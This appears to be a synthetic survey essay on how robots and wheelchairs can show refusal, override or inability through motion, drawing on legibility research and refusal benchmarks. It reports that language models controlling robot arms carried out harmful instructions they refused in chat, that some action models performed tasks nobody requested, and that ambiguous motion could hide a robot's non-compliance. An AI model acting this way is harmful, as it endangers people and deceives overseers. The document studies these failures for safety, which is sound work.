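# How a robot can show, without words, that it is refusing or overriding an instruction

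## What a robot's refusal has to tell a person

People can instruct robots and other powered machines by speaking, pushing a joystick or turning a steering wheel. A machine refuses when it interprets an instruction correctly but is programmed not to carry it out. It overrides when it replaces or alters a person's command while the person is still giving it. Engineers build in both behaviours, mostly for safety. Many of these machines have no voice, or no time to use one, so the person must judge from motion, force and timing alone whether the machine is refusing or overriding.

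If a powered wheelchair does not move when its user pushes the joystick forward, the user cannot tell by feel whether the chair is broken, unable to move, refusing, mistaken or waiting. A cable may have come loose. The front wheels may be up against a door sill that the motors cannot climb. The sensors may have detected a step down, so the software is holding the brakes on. The software may have wrongly guessed that the user is heading for the desk on the left, and be treating the forward push as a slip of the hand. Or the chair may be waiting for someone to walk past and will set off in two seconds.

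What the user ought to do next differs each time. A loose cable calls for a mechanic and a door sill for a run-up. At a step the user should look down before doing anything else. A wrong guess needs correcting, and a pause for a passer-by needs only patience. To choose, the user would have to learn four things from the chair:

1. that it is resisting, since otherwise a refusal passes for a fault;
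2. what it is resisting, because a chair that will not go down a step may still turn or reverse;
3. why, which separates a real hazard from a wrong guess;
4. how to object.

A user contests a machine's resistance by objecting in a way that can change what the machine does. The user can overrule the chair by forcing the instruction through, or can correct the reasons it is acting on. Either would work if the chair has mistaken a dark rug for a stairwell.

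### Saying it in words

Speech can convey all four. *Sorry, I Can't Do That* (Briggs and Scheutz, 2015) describes a small humanoid robot standing at the edge of a drop. The operator tells it to walk forward. Its sonar finds nothing to stand on, and the robot answers, "Sorry, I cannot do that as there is no support ahead." The operator repeats the command, and the robot objects that walking forward is unsafe. The operator then promises to catch it. The robot accepts this and walks at the next command. It complies because the promise removes its reason for refusing, not because the operator overrules it. The exchange was a software demonstration without outside participants, but it illustrates what a wordless signal has to replace.

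That exchange could not happen in many situations. Noise on a factory floor or a busy street drowns out speech. A deaf user does not hear it, and a user with a cognitive impairment may forget an explanation before acting on it. A surgeon with both hands on the instruments cannot press a button to ask for more detail. Many devices have no loudspeaker. Speech is also slow. At an ordinary 150 words a minute, the robot's sentence about the missing support takes more than four seconds, and a wheelchair at walking pace covers about five metres in that time. Even if the chair brakes first and explains afterwards, the user feels the braking at once and has begun to work out why before the first word arrives.

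### Reasons for refusing, and who may insist

How much a signal has to distinguish depends on how many reasons a machine can have. Briggs and Scheutz listed five questions that a robot should settle before it accepts an instruction to do X:

1. Knowledge: does it know how to do X?
2. Capacity: is it physically able to do X now, and is it normally able to?
3. Goal priority and timing: can it do X right now?
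4. Social role and obligation: does its role oblige it to do X?
5. Normative permissibility: would X violate any normative principle?

Their program combines obligation and permissibility in a single rule:

obl(α, φ) ∧ ¬per(α, ¬φ) ⇒ goal(α, φ)

The robot adopts what the person wants done as a goal if it is obligated to do it and has no permission to leave it undone. Under another rule, the robot has that permission whenever the action might harm someone, including the robot itself. Walking forward with no support ahead counts as harmful unless an exception applies, and the operator's promise is the exception here.

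In the position paper *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) draw on these tests to discuss which refusals people should have to accept. They propose that a machine check an instruction for feasibility, then safety, then conflict with norms, then efficiency. If the machine refuses, it must give its reasons, and if the user objects, it must deliberate again. Their verdicts on who makes the final decision are below, with examples mostly from the paper.

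| Reason for refusing | Example | May the user overrule it? |
|---|---|---|
| Not feasible | Making a sandwich in a house with no food | No |
| Unsafe for the user | A risky surgical approach that the surgeon thinks necessary | Yes |
| Unsafe for the environment | An order that endangers workers near an industrial robot | No |
| Unsafe for the machine | Taking a robot taxi off-road, which would damage it | Only in an emergency |
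| Unethical | Sending phishing emails | Yes |
| Antisocial | No clear example | Yes |
| Illegal | An illegal U-turn on an empty street | Yes |
| Inefficient | Cleaning a spill that another robot is due to clean | Only in an emergency |

Slavkovik and colleagues count inability as a ground for refusal. Strictly, inability is not refusal, since a chair stuck on a sill has not decided anything, but it belongs in the list because the user has to tell the two apart. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), a benchmark of instructions that robot agents should decline, includes false premises, a category that fits neither scheme well. If someone asks a robot to shut a drawer that is already shut, the robot's stillness means that there is nothing to do.

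The 2026 position paper is inconsistent about whether people should be able to challenge a refusal meant to protect them, which is the case that matters most to anyone whom a machine carries or guides. In its opening example, a blind owner commands a robot guide dog to cross on a green light, but a driver is running the red. (Trainers of real guide dogs call refusing such a command intelligent disobedience.) Slavkovik and colleagues put this example among those where obeying would cause direct and serious harm, and where the operator should have no choice. Yet in their discussion of safety they argue that a refusal made to protect the person giving the command, as the guide dog's would be, should be open to challenge, and the table has a plain "yes" in that row.

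Their surgeon example does not settle the matter, because the patient bears the risk. A better answer may be to extend their rule for breaking norms, under which whoever forces the machine must understand that a violation will occur and accept liability for it. If that rule also covered safety, a wheelchair user who has seen the step and still wants to go down it could overrule the chair, but the owner at the crossing could not, because she does not know about the car. The right to overrule would then depend on whether the person knew the reason for the refusal, and a machine that stopped without conveying one would leave its user without that right.

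Most research on refusal assumes that the robot gives its reason in words. *When Robots Say No* (Kuzmenko and Shvai, 2025) introduces the Empathic Ethical Disobedience benchmark, a simulation in which a robot receives commands of uncertain risk and picks one of seven responses. It can comply, refuse plainly, refuse with an explanation, add empathy or a constructive alternative to that explanation, ask for clarification, or propose something else. Every response except compliance is verbal. To base the simulated people on real ones, Kuzmenko and Shvai had 54 participants read ten short scenes, such as a supervisor telling a robot to carry a crate above its rated load. On a seven-point scale, participants rated their trust at 2.84 for a robot that complied, 6.11 for one that refused with empathy, and 6.20 for one that refused and offered an alternative.

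Those differences are large, but every request was plainly risky, so the readers could see that the robot was right. None of them rated a bare refusal, which is the nearest verbal equivalent of a chair that simply stops. When Kuzmenko and Shvai removed the options to clarify and to propose alternatives in their simulation, the share of risky commands that ended in actual harm rose from 1.7% to 5.0%. This suggests that a machine that can only obey or refuse may be less safe as well as less polite.

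### When the machine mixes the commands

A wheelchair does not receive one instruction, consider it and reply. The joystick sends a fresh command many times a second, and the software can alter each one on its way to the motors. This is shared control: a person and a machine both determine the motion of one device at the same time. A common form of it, blending, computes a weighted average:

a = b × (person's command) + (1 − b) × (machine's command)

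The result, a, is the command that reaches the motors. The weight b, between 0 and 1, is the person's share of control. At b = 1 the person drives alone, and at b = 0 the machine does. On a wheelchair, each command has a forward speed and a rate of turn, and the formula applies to both. A designer can fix b in advance or let it fall as an obstacle comes closer.

Suppose the user asks for 1 metre per second, the machine commands a stop, and b, the weight given to the user's command, is 0.3. The chair moves forward at 0.3 metres per second. The user knows what she asked for and can feel the chair's speed, but she knows neither b nor the machine's command. The speed would be the same if the machine had taken over completely (b = 0) and commanded 0.3 metres per second, or if b were 0.65 and the machine were commanding full reverse. A weak battery could also produce it. So the user cannot tell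 from the motion how much the machine's command differs from hers, or whether it differs at all. Pushing harder will not help, because the stick is already fully forward.

In haptic shared control, the machine applies force to the control that the person is holding. If the two disagree, the person can feel which way the machine is pushing and push back.

### How current robot models decline

Many new robots run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction in ordinary language directly into movement. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, tested six such models in a simulated kitchen. When given no instruction, every model started to move in all 200 of its trials, and five of them completed some task that nobody had asked for in 30.5% to 94% of trials. Two of the models also received impossible instructions, such as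 to eat the cream cheese. Neither held still once in 400 trials, and they carried out some other task in 61% and 73% of them.

The training data partly explain this. They pair every input with a demonstrated action, and some teams remove the moments when the robot stands still, so a model gets no examples of holding back. Adding the sentence "if no task is given do not move" to the instruction did not stop any of the six.

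A robot can fail at a task without refusing it. *ConflictVLA-Bench* (Hou, Wu and Chang, 2026) gave eight models instructions with a false premise, such as naming an object that was not in the scene. One model, π0.5, still completed the original task in 77.2% of runs, compared with 94.5% when the instruction was valid. In runs where a model failed but had managed the valid version, the robot's hand mostly followed the path it would have taken with the valid instruction. Over the first 20 actions, the average similarity between the two paths was between 0.65 and 0.85, where the maximum is 1. An onlooker would probably have seen a clumsy attempt at the task rather than a refusal.

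General-purpose language models that refuse a harmful request in conversation may still carry it out when they control a robot. Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, put seven such models in control of a two-armed robot and gave them harmful instructions, such as to put a can of compressed air on a burner. The models refused 73% of the requests as text, but only 18% to 25% when they controlled the robot in simulation, depending on the method of control. Tests on the physical robot gave similar figures. Only 12 of the 214 safety refusals in the physical tests came in the middle of a task, so these trials give little evidence of how such a robot would break off a movement.

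Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) pairs a reasoning model, which plans and gives orders, with an action model that moves the robot. Its safety measures range from respectful dialogue to collision avoidance. For the next generation, Google DeepMind (2026) introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark that measures whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe requests from the action model and asks for human help when it is unsure. The reasoning model can also bring the robot to a safe stop if someone comes too close. According to its model card (Google DeepMind, 2026), the reasoning model outputs text. But action is the only listed output of Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2*, an action model for robots without a reliable network connection, so if it ran alone it could refuse only through movement.

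Two research groups have built the refusal into the robot's movement. In *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to abandon a prohibited task partway by holding the arm still and leaving the gripper as it was. In simulation, this cut completion of prohibited tasks from 99.7% to 1.3% without dropping any objects, whereas some rival methods left the task unfinished by letting go of the bottle. These results measure safety, but a person in the room could still interpret an arm holding a bottle motionless above a rack in the same five ways as the wheelchair.

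In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) generated a different kind of refusal, in which the robot begins the harmless part of the task, approaches the place where the harm would occur, and returns to its resting position before the point of no return. They designed these movements to train a model not to finish the act. Still, a hand that moves towards a power socket and then withdraws gives an observer some evidence of what the robot is refusing to do, which a frozen arm does not, though the observer could also mistake the movement for a failed attempt. Whether it looks like a refusal or a failure depends on the motion's legibility, meaning how quickly and confidently someone can infer a robot's goal from the movement so far.

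## Robot arms that move so as to reveal their goal

When two cups stand close together and a robot arm reaches straight for one of them, an onlooker cannot tell which cup it will take until the hand is almost there. If the hand first swings out to the side, away from the other cup, the onlooker can tell much sooner, although the movement takes longer and looks slightly odd. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) used this contrast to separate two properties that roboticists had often treated as one. The straight reach is more predictable, meaning that it better matches the movement an observer would expect if they already knew the goal. The swing is more legible because an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it sooner from the movement.

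A person who has given a robot an instruction expects a certain movement, but she has to infer from the robot's actual movement whether it is carrying the instruction out.

### Inferring a goal from a movement

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, set out the mathematics in full. They start from the finding in developmental psychology that people, including infants, expect others to pursue their goals efficiently. A cost function, C, defines efficiency, and the most predictable path to a goal is the one with the lowest C. For example, if observers expect the robot to take the shortest route, C is the length of the path.

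To model the opposite inference, they use Bayes' rule. The probability of a goal, given the motion so far, is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the probability of seeing that motion if the robot were pursuing that goal. They assume that a path becomes exponentially less likely as its cost rises. In principle, the observer would add up all the paths to a goal that begin with the observed motion and divide by all the paths to that goal. Since that sum is impractical, Dragan and Srinivasa let the cheapest path stand in for the rest, which gives:

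P(G | motion so far) ∝ P(G) × exp(−extra cost for G)

extra cost for G = C(start → here) + V(here → G) − V(start → G)

V is the lowest possible cost between two points. The extra cost is therefore how much longer the route so far has made the trip to G.

The legibility score averages the probability of the robot's actual goal, G*, over the whole movement:

legibility = ∫ P(G* | motion up to t) f(t) dt ÷ ∫ f(t) dt, with for example f(t) = T − t

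T is the duration of the movement. The weight f(t) is greatest at the start and falls to zero at the end, so a path scores well if it makes the goal clear early.

Suppose the hand starts at (0, 0), the cups are at (10, 2) and (10, −2), and the robot is reaching for the first cup. The observer initially considers the cups equally likely and judges paths by their length. Halfway along the straight path to the first cup, the hand is at (5, 1). Continuing to the first cup adds no extra distance, but turning towards the second would make the whole path 10.93 long, which is 0.73 longer than the direct path of 10.20. The observer therefore gives the first cup a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + e^−0.73), or about 0.68.

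If the hand instead passes through (5, 3), the detour adds 0.73 to the straight-line distance to the first cup but would add 2.70 to the distance to the second, so the probability that it is reaching for the first rises to about 0.88. The whole path lengthens from about 10.2 to 10.9, or 7%. The probability also rises earlier. A quarter of the way across, it is already 0.68 on the exaggerated path, compared with 0.56 on the straight one.

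The exaggeration emerged without being programmed when Dragan and Srinivasa started from the predictable path and had the computer adjust it repeatedly to raise the score. Animators have long used exaggeration for the same purpose. It doesn't help when the goal is the middle one of three, because bending either way points to a neighbour. The most legible path is then the straight one. The optimiser may also send the hand closer to an obstacle than people expect, if that makes the two goals easier to tell apart.

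### How people interpreted the movements

Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online and showed them slowed-down videos of a reach towards one of two objects. The character reaching was a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB, or a human whose head was cropped out to hide their gaze. Each character made one straight reach and one exaggerated reach. Some participants knew the goal, drew the path they expected, and rated from 1 to 7 how well the video matched it. Others did not know the goal and stopped the video as soon as they thought they could identify it.

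In the guessing task, earlier correct answers earned more points, and wrong answers earned none. Guesses averaged 6.75 points for the exaggerated reach and 5.73 for the straight one, compared with 2.5 for random guessing. In the rating task, people rated the straight reach 0.8 points higher for matching their expectations. Both differences were statistically significant, but the type of reach accounted for only about 2% of the variation in each task.

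The rating result did not hold for HERB, whose exaggerated reach matched expectations at least as well as its straight one. When Dragan and Srinivasa asked five more people how they thought HERB would reach, they got five different answers. One person thought its hand was so big that it would knock over the other object, and another expected it to move one joint at a time. The model needs a cost function that captures what the observer expects, but people who have never seen a particular robot may expect it to move in different ways.

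Dragan's doctoral thesis, *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, describes a study in which 18 people worked with a robot, HERB, to fill tea orders instead of only watching it. HERB reached for a coloured cup, and the participant had to work out which one and collect the matching ingredients. Teams worked more effectively and fluently with legible motion than with predictable motion, but that difference was smaller than the advantage both had over motion planned only to avoid collisions.

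### Too much exaggeration

Dragan and Srinivasa used a cost function that penalises the square of the speed. With this function and two goals, bending the path further from the wrong goal always raises the legibility score, so the optimiser can make a movement as strange as time allows. To prevent this, they imposed a "trust region", which excludes any path whose total cost exceeds a limit, β.

Dragan and Srinivasa tested seven paths on 320 people, and used the answers of 297 after removing incomplete and inattentive ones. Each person watched a 28-second video of a dot moving to one of two goals. One path was predictable, and the other six had limits that doubled from 10 to 320. All the paths with a limit of 20 or more were significantly more legible than the predictable path. Legibility peaked at a limit of 40 and did not fall significantly at higher limits, though Dragan and Srinivasa had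 expected it to.

This may be because people answered either near the beginning or near the end at the largest limit, so the score did not capture what they believed in the middle. Dragan and Srinivasa then showed 90 people only the first half of three of the paths. Participants were more accurate and more confident with the limit of 40 than with either the predictable path or the limit of 320. They also believed more strongly at 320 than at 40 that the dot was heading for neither goal. The question does not explain this difference because it was the same for every path, though it may have suggested the idea to them.

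The two-goal formula does not allow for the possibility that the robot is pursuing neither goal. In *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2021) added a hypothesis that the robot is doing something the observer has not thought of. Because this hypothesis predicts no particular movement, it gives every movement the same small probability. They pointed out that earlier work on legibility had in effect given it a prior of zero, so a very roundabout route to one goal could count as legible if it was an even worse route to the others. Their argument is theoretical, and they did not test it on people.

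In the cup example, suppose that "something else" has a constant weight of 0.1 and a cup that the hand is approaching directly has a weight of 1. The 0.1 is arbitrary, but any value above zero has a similar effect.

| Hand passes through | Total path length | First cup, if only the cups are possible | First cup, if "something else" is possible | "Something else" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 1) | 10.2 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.06 |
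| (5, 3) | 10.9 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.15 |
| (5, 6) | 14.2 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.84 |

With the extra hypothesis, the probability of the first cup peaks at about 0.75, when the hand passes near (5, 2.6), and falls beyond that. Dragan explains the trust region similarly, as a cap on how probable "something else" can become. She adds that it is only an approximation and someone still has to tune the limit.

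### Adding refusal to the model

None of the participants in these experiments told the robot what to do, so applying the results to refusal is an inference. It also requires adding "it is not doing what I asked" to the list of hypotheses, because the original model assumes that the robot is pursuing one of a known set of goals.

Once an observer considers that a robot might disobey, exaggerating its movement becomes risky even if it is obeying. A detour helps a bystander who does not know which cup the robot is fetching. The person who asked for the cup knows which one the robot should fetch, but wants to check that it is doing so. To her, a straight path is the best evidence of obedience, and a wide detour may look like disobedience or a fault. The detour helps her only if she doubts that the robot understood which cup she meant.

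When a robot declines a request and brings a different cup, perhaps because the requested one is cracked, its motion has to overcome the person's expectation that it will obey. If she gives the requested cup a prior of 0.9 and the other 0.1, instead of equal priors, and the hand heads straight for the other cup, the formula gives that cup a probability of only 0.19 at the halfway point. Exaggerating the motion by passing through (5, −3) raises this to 0.44, so she would still think the robot was slightly more likely to be obeying. More exaggeration would help in the two-cup model, but it would also make "something else" more likely. Even when she recognises which cup the robot is going for, she cannot tell whether it refused her request or misheard it.

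A robot that refuses by staying still gives a person watching even less evidence of its goal. If she is modeled as comparing path lengths, a motionless hand adds no length to the path to any goal, so her beliefs about the goal don't change. In practice she would become suspicious after a few seconds, but a model based only on distance doesn't account for waiting. The arm that Liu and colleagues trained to freeze partway through a prohibited task has the same problem, because its motion before the freeze still indicates that the task is its goal.

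"Something else" cannot serve as a refusal hypothesis either. It also covers faults and misunderstandings, and because it gives every movement the same probability, no movement can count as evidence for refusal in particular. A legible refusal would need a characteristic movement that people expect from a robot that is refusing but not from one that is broken. The reach-and-withdraw movements that Chen and colleagues generated are a candidate. States other than goals can also be legible. In *Anatomy of Uncertainty*, Bector, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) found that people recognised hesitance and fear in an arm's motion more often than they would by chance.

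But the five different expectations of HERB suggest that people would not agree on what a refusal looks like unless someone taught them. Dragan and Srinivasa's preliminary work on teaching people how a robot moves found that familiarity helped when the motion was fairly natural, but had severe limitations, especially when it was less natural. In favour of teaching, Sreedharan and colleagues suggest that people who know a robot is trying to communicate may better tolerate its detours.

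### When to exaggerate, and about what

A robot should exaggerate its movements sparingly if exaggeration can look like disobedience. *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this. It uses a diffusion policy, which generates a movement by starting from random noise and refining it in steps. If another possible goal lies inside an ellipse drawn around the route to the real one, the system steers the refinement towards legible motion. Otherwise, it steers towards the most efficient path. In simulated reaching and driving tasks, the system made motion more legible in ambiguous scenes and kept it efficient elsewhere.

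*Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (Shi, Grislain and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to adjust how much a robot exaggerates its motion. The setting runs from −1 for the most ambiguous motion, through 0 for predictable motion, to 1 for the most legible. One diffusion model draws a path at the chosen setting, and another turns the path into commands for the robot. In a simulated task with two blocks, the arm always reached the right block at the most legible setting. It scored 3.88 on a measure of how clearly the hand keeps away from the wrong block, compared with 3.05 for an ordinary diffusion policy. A second score, for how clearly each position points to the goal, improved steadily as the setting increased.

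Shi and colleagues' study had no human participants, and both of its scores depend only on where the hand is relative to the blocks. Neither score allows for an observer deciding that the hand is heading for neither block, so the scores cannot show at what setting the motion would start to look wrong. A designer could also use the ambiguous end of the scale to conceal for as long as possible that a robot is not doing what someone asked.

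A designer also has to choose what the motion should reveal, which need not be a destination. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) uses legible motion to show a user which goal the robot has inferred from her commands. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026) compared revealing a robot's destination with revealing the side on which it would pass a person. Forty-five people walked back and forth in a corridor 2 metres wide, repeatedly meeting a wheeled robot head-on. One version of the robot made its destination clear, which in a corridor means driving straight at the far end. Three others showed which side they would pass on, and a fifth had no legibility term.

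Goyal and colleagues measured how many seconds before the closest approach the two parties were on courses that would keep them at least 0.8 metres apart. This lead time was 0.08 seconds when the robot revealed its destination, no better than the 0.28 seconds without any legibility. It rose to 1.63 seconds with the best of the versions that signalled a passing side, which reinforced whichever side was emerging from both parties' movements. Everyone in the corridor could already see where the robot was going, so revealing its destination didn't help. By the same reasoning, a robot that is refusing an instruction should probably show that it is not complying, as well as where its hand is going.

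One of the passing-side versions chose its side at random and kept to it whatever the pedestrian did, so it is the closest in the study to a robot that will not give way. It settled encounters early, at 1.22 seconds, but making its intentions clear did not make up for its failure to respond. Participants rated its competence at 5.05 out of 9, the same as the robot with no legibility and below the two versions that adapted, which scored 5.66 and 5.75. One participant complained that it "didn't adapt to my walking style".

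Forty-five other people walked the corridor while listening to a spoken passage and answering questions about it on a phone. Goyal and colleagues' formula for the pedestrian's beliefs divides every cost by λ, a number that is larger for a less attentive person. With λ = 4, the first cup's probability at (5, 3) on the exaggerated path would be 0.62 instead of 0.88. But legible motion still worked in the corridor. Encounters settled 2.35 seconds before the closest approach with the best legible version, and 0.81 seconds before it without legibility. The distracted walkers' ratings of the robots did not differ significantly.

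People can evidently adjust to a robot's movement without forming a clear opinion of it. Even the undistracted group's answers did not differ significantly between versions when they were asked whether they could quickly tell where the robot was heading. Adjusting this way is enough for passing in a corridor, but it would not be enough for refusal, because someone who steers around a robot's resistance without noticing it will not think to object.

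### Motion compared with lights, text and speech

Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026), in *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, compared body movement with lights, a text display and spoken phrases on Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, Spot. They showed 210 people ten short videos each and asked them to choose, from six answers, what the robot would do next. In some videos, the robot leaned or pointed its arm to signal a turn, or bowed, crouched or sat to show that it would let a pedestrian go first.

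With no signal, people answered correctly about 14% of the time, roughly the rate expected from guessing. Body movement raised this to 44%, lights to 58%, speech to 82% and text to 88%. Although body movement made people more accurate, it lowered their average confidence from about 4.7 to 4.2 on a seven-point scale. Combining channels did not make people more accurate than speech or text alone. Confidence dropped more when body movement contradicted another signal than when two of the other signals contradicted each other.

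The comparison gave text and speech an advantage, because they named the action, as in "TURNING LEFT", and an online video has no street noise or awkward viewing angle. Cohen and colleagues also designed the body movements by hand and did not optimise them for legibility. Of these movements, bowing and crouching come closest to showing that a robot is declining to go ahead, but they report accuracy only for each channel as a whole, so it is unclear whether people understood a crouch as well as a lean.

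Lights did better than body movement here, and an earlier study had a similar result. *Methods for Expressing Robot Intent for Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspaces* (LeMasurier, Bejerano and colleagues, 2021) tested three lights and three motions as signals that a robot was about to move, while people sorted coloured blocks with it at a table. According to the project's page, *Robot Intent Signaling*, the light closest to the work area tended to be the most noticeable and least confusing. But a light needs an agreed meaning. *Human-Robot Communication*, a paper on light signals, notes that designers use the same combinations for different operating states, so a light that means "refusing" on one machine could mean "faulty" on another.

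Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* that motion should still be the robot's main signal, supplemented by others. When motion cannot resolve an ambiguity, they recommend that the robot explicitly yield or ask for clarification. A robot with no voice or display cannot easily ask. It can yield, but they also warn that people may be unable to tell whether a hesitating robot is being cautious, giving way, replanning or failing.

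## Showing inability by motion, and having it mistaken for disobedience

A robot that cannot lift a cup may look the same as one that refuses to, with its hand around a cup that stays on the table. Two experiments tested whether a robot can show through movement that it is unable to do a task, and their results seem to conflict. In one, nearly everyone recognised what the robot was trying to do, and its movement helped them work out what was stopping it. In the other, viewers found the robot's movements confusing and interpreted a shake of its head as disobedience.

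### Straining at a cup that is too heavy

*Expressing Robot Incapability* (Kwon, Huang and Dragan, 2018) presents an encouraging way for a stuck robot to show both what it is trying to do and why it cannot. If the robot simply goes as far as it can and stops, it may fail before its goal is obvious. The program instead continues the movement with whatever parts of the robot are still free, much as a person tugging at an overloaded suitcase raises an elbow and a shoulder while the hand stays in place.

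For the cup, the program works as follows:

1. The robot reaches for the cup and grips it. The hand can go no further, so this is the failure point, x_f.
2. The program finds the place that the hand would have reached if the cup had been lighter. This is x_d, directly above x_f.
3. It searches for a movement in which the hand stays at x_f while the elbow, shoulder and base each imitate the hand's missing movement from x_f to x_d.
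4. The robot makes that movement, reverses it, and repeats the pair twice more.

Step 3 is an optimisation problem:

minimise Σ d(part's movement, x_d − x_f) + (1/λ) Σ ‖ξ(t+1) − ξ(t)‖²

subject to: the hand is at x_f at every moment, and nothing collides

The first sum runs over the elbow, shoulder and base, and d measures how much each part's movement differs from the one the hand would have made. The second sum penalizes large jumps from one moment to the next in ξ(t), the robot's whole posture at time t, and λ sets how much that smoothness matters.

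The choice of d turned out to be important. Kwon and colleagues settled on

d = −‖v‖ ‖w‖ (cos θ)^k

where v is the part's movement, w is the hand's missing movement, and θ is the angle between them. Lower scores are better, so the formula rewards movements that are large and in the right direction. A higher k makes direction count for more.

If the hand would have risen 10 cm, an elbow that rises 10 cm straight up scores −100 whatever the value of k. An elbow that travels 24 cm at 60° to the vertical moves mostly sideways, yet with k = 1 it scores −120, which is better. With k = 3 it scores only −30, so the straight lift scores better. The simulated robot had the same problem with k = 1, when its elbow twisted in towards the centre of its body. Scoring the squared difference between the two movements instead produced too little motion, and the robot barely moved when its task was to push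 a shelf that would not budge.

Kwon and colleagues also tried having the rest of the robot imitate something other than the hand:

| What the robot imitates | Cup too heavy to lift | Shelf that will not budge |
|---|---|---|
| The joint angles of a successful attempt | Elbow drops | Robot backs away, as if pulling |
| The path each part would take in a successful attempt | Looks like lifting | Robot swings to the left |
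| The path the hand would take | Elbow rises | Robot moves towards the shelf |

Both alternatives failed because the parts of an arm do not all move the way the hand does. A successful push would leave the arm straight, but when the hand is stuck against the shelf, the robot can straighten its arm only by moving its body backwards. A successful push would also bring the elbow in slightly to the left, and the program exaggerated that small sideways movement until people could see nothing else. It is better to copy the hand's path, because an onlooker thinks about where the hand is going.

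### What viewers understood

Before the main experiment, Kwon and colleagues adjusted the timing of the robot's movements. They told 60 people online what the robot was trying to do and why it could not, then showed them attempts at three speeds, each followed by a return at moderate speed. The fast attempt was ranked first by 58%. Another 60 people compared a single attempt with three in a row, and thought that three made both the goal and the cause clearer. These people already knew the goal and the cause, so they were judging how well a movement fitted an explanation rather than working one out.

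The 120 people in the main experiment did have to work it out. Each watched a simulated robot fail at one of five tasks: lifting the cup, opening a locked cabinet, turning a locked door handle, pushing the shelf forwards or pushing it sideways. Half saw the optimised movement, and the other half saw a method from earlier research in which the robot repeatedly draws its hand back from the object and returns to it. Both used three repetitions and the same speeds, but Kwon and colleagues had chosen those settings by testing only the optimised movement.

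When participants ranked four possible goals, 95% of those who saw the optimised movement put the right one first, compared with 60% of those who saw the repeated failure. The gains were largest for the two pushing tasks. A hand resting against a shelf could be doing many things, whereas a hand closing around a cup already suggests lifting.

Participants also ranked five possible causes. The true cause had an average rank of 3.02 with the repeated failure, almost exactly the 3 expected from random ordering, and 1.98 with the optimised movement. Kwon and colleagues accepted one of the other four causes, that the robot was not strong enough, as plausible, since the movement would look the same whether the robot was weak or the cup was heavy. An average near 2 could mean that most people ranked weakness first and the true cause second, or that some people still preferred an explanation that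 was simply wrong.

When people saw the optimised movement, they gave lower ratings on average to the three wrong explanations: that the robot had broken down or its software had crashed, that it did not know how to do the task, and that it was waiting for permission. This suggests that movement can help people distinguish a robot that is unable to do a task from one that is broken, which would be useful to someone sitting in a motionless wheelchair.

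Kwon and colleagues' experiment tested whether people could recognise a physical obstacle, not whether they could rule out unwillingness, so it is not evidence about refusal. Participants could not choose the explanation that the robot understood what to do and had decided against it. The closest option was "waiting for permission", but a robot waiting for permission would do the task as soon as somebody gave it. The researchers also combined the ratings for the three wrong causes, so it is unclear how many people suspected that the robot was waiting.

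### A cup just out of reach

Unwillingness did come up in an online experiment that Han and Yanco (2020) describe in *Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures*. They showed 372 people a video of Baxter, a robot with arms and a movable head, which had been asked to hand over a cup. The cup was slightly out of reach, but they did not tell the viewers that.

The video had six versions. The robot did nothing, turned its head to look at the cup, or looked at the cup and repeatedly moved its arm towards it. In half of the versions it also shook its head. The looking and reaching were meant to hint that the cup was too far away.

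In all six versions, viewers wanted an explanation. They interpreted the headshake as disobedience, and when the robot shook its head without moving its arm, they wanted to know why it had disobeyed. When it reached, they were unsure what it intended and wanted to know why it kept moving its arm. When it did nothing, they asked about its earlier actions.

The headshake seems to have implied disobedience mainly when the arm was still. Han and Yanco do not report a test of that difference, but it makes sense. A robot visibly reaching for a cup is at least trying to do what the person asked, so the headshake is easier to read as "I can't".

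Most of the 372 also wrote down why they wanted an explanation. Han and Yanco sorted the answers into categories, and one answer could belong to several:

| Why viewers wanted an explanation | Number of people |
|---|---|
| The failure was not what they expected | 98 |
| To confirm that the robot was able to do the task and would do it correctly | 82 |
| To understand the robot better | 53 |
| To fix the robot, help it or have someone repair it | 43 |
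| To correct their own behaviour or request | 21 |

People in the last two groups wanted to act on the explanation, and the right action depended on it. Moving the cup a few centimetres would have solved the problem. Calling the manufacturer, which some of them suggested, would have wasted time, and so would rephrasing the request.

Han and Yanco published the full results with a colleague in 2021. The headshake was worse than unhelpful. It made the robot's behaviour more unexpected in every condition, according to a summary in *Human Perception of Robot Failure and Explanation During a Pick-and-Place Task* (Ngo, Carter and Steinfeld, 2024). Viewers also found it unexpected when the robot did nothing, but they gave a neutral rating when it looked at the cup without shaking its head, whether or not it also reached.

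Ngo and colleagues repeated part of the experiment in person with 24 people and a different robot, a Fetch, which has one arm and no face. The robot first moved two blocks successfully. Then it failed to move another because the block was out of reach, was too wide for the gripper, slipped from its grip, or did not exist and had been detected by mistake. Finally, it explained the failure by looking at the place, either with no other signal or together with an arm movement, an image projected on the table, or speech.

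Looking and arm movement got neutral ratings for unexpectedness, as they had online, but participants did not much like either as an explanation. They wanted the robot to announce a failure aloud and, on average, mildly disagreed that they preferred non-verbal actions. When the robot had spoken, they also agreed much more strongly that a person should explain the failure in the same way, by 2.0 to 2.5 points on a seven-point scale, depending on the silent method used for comparison.

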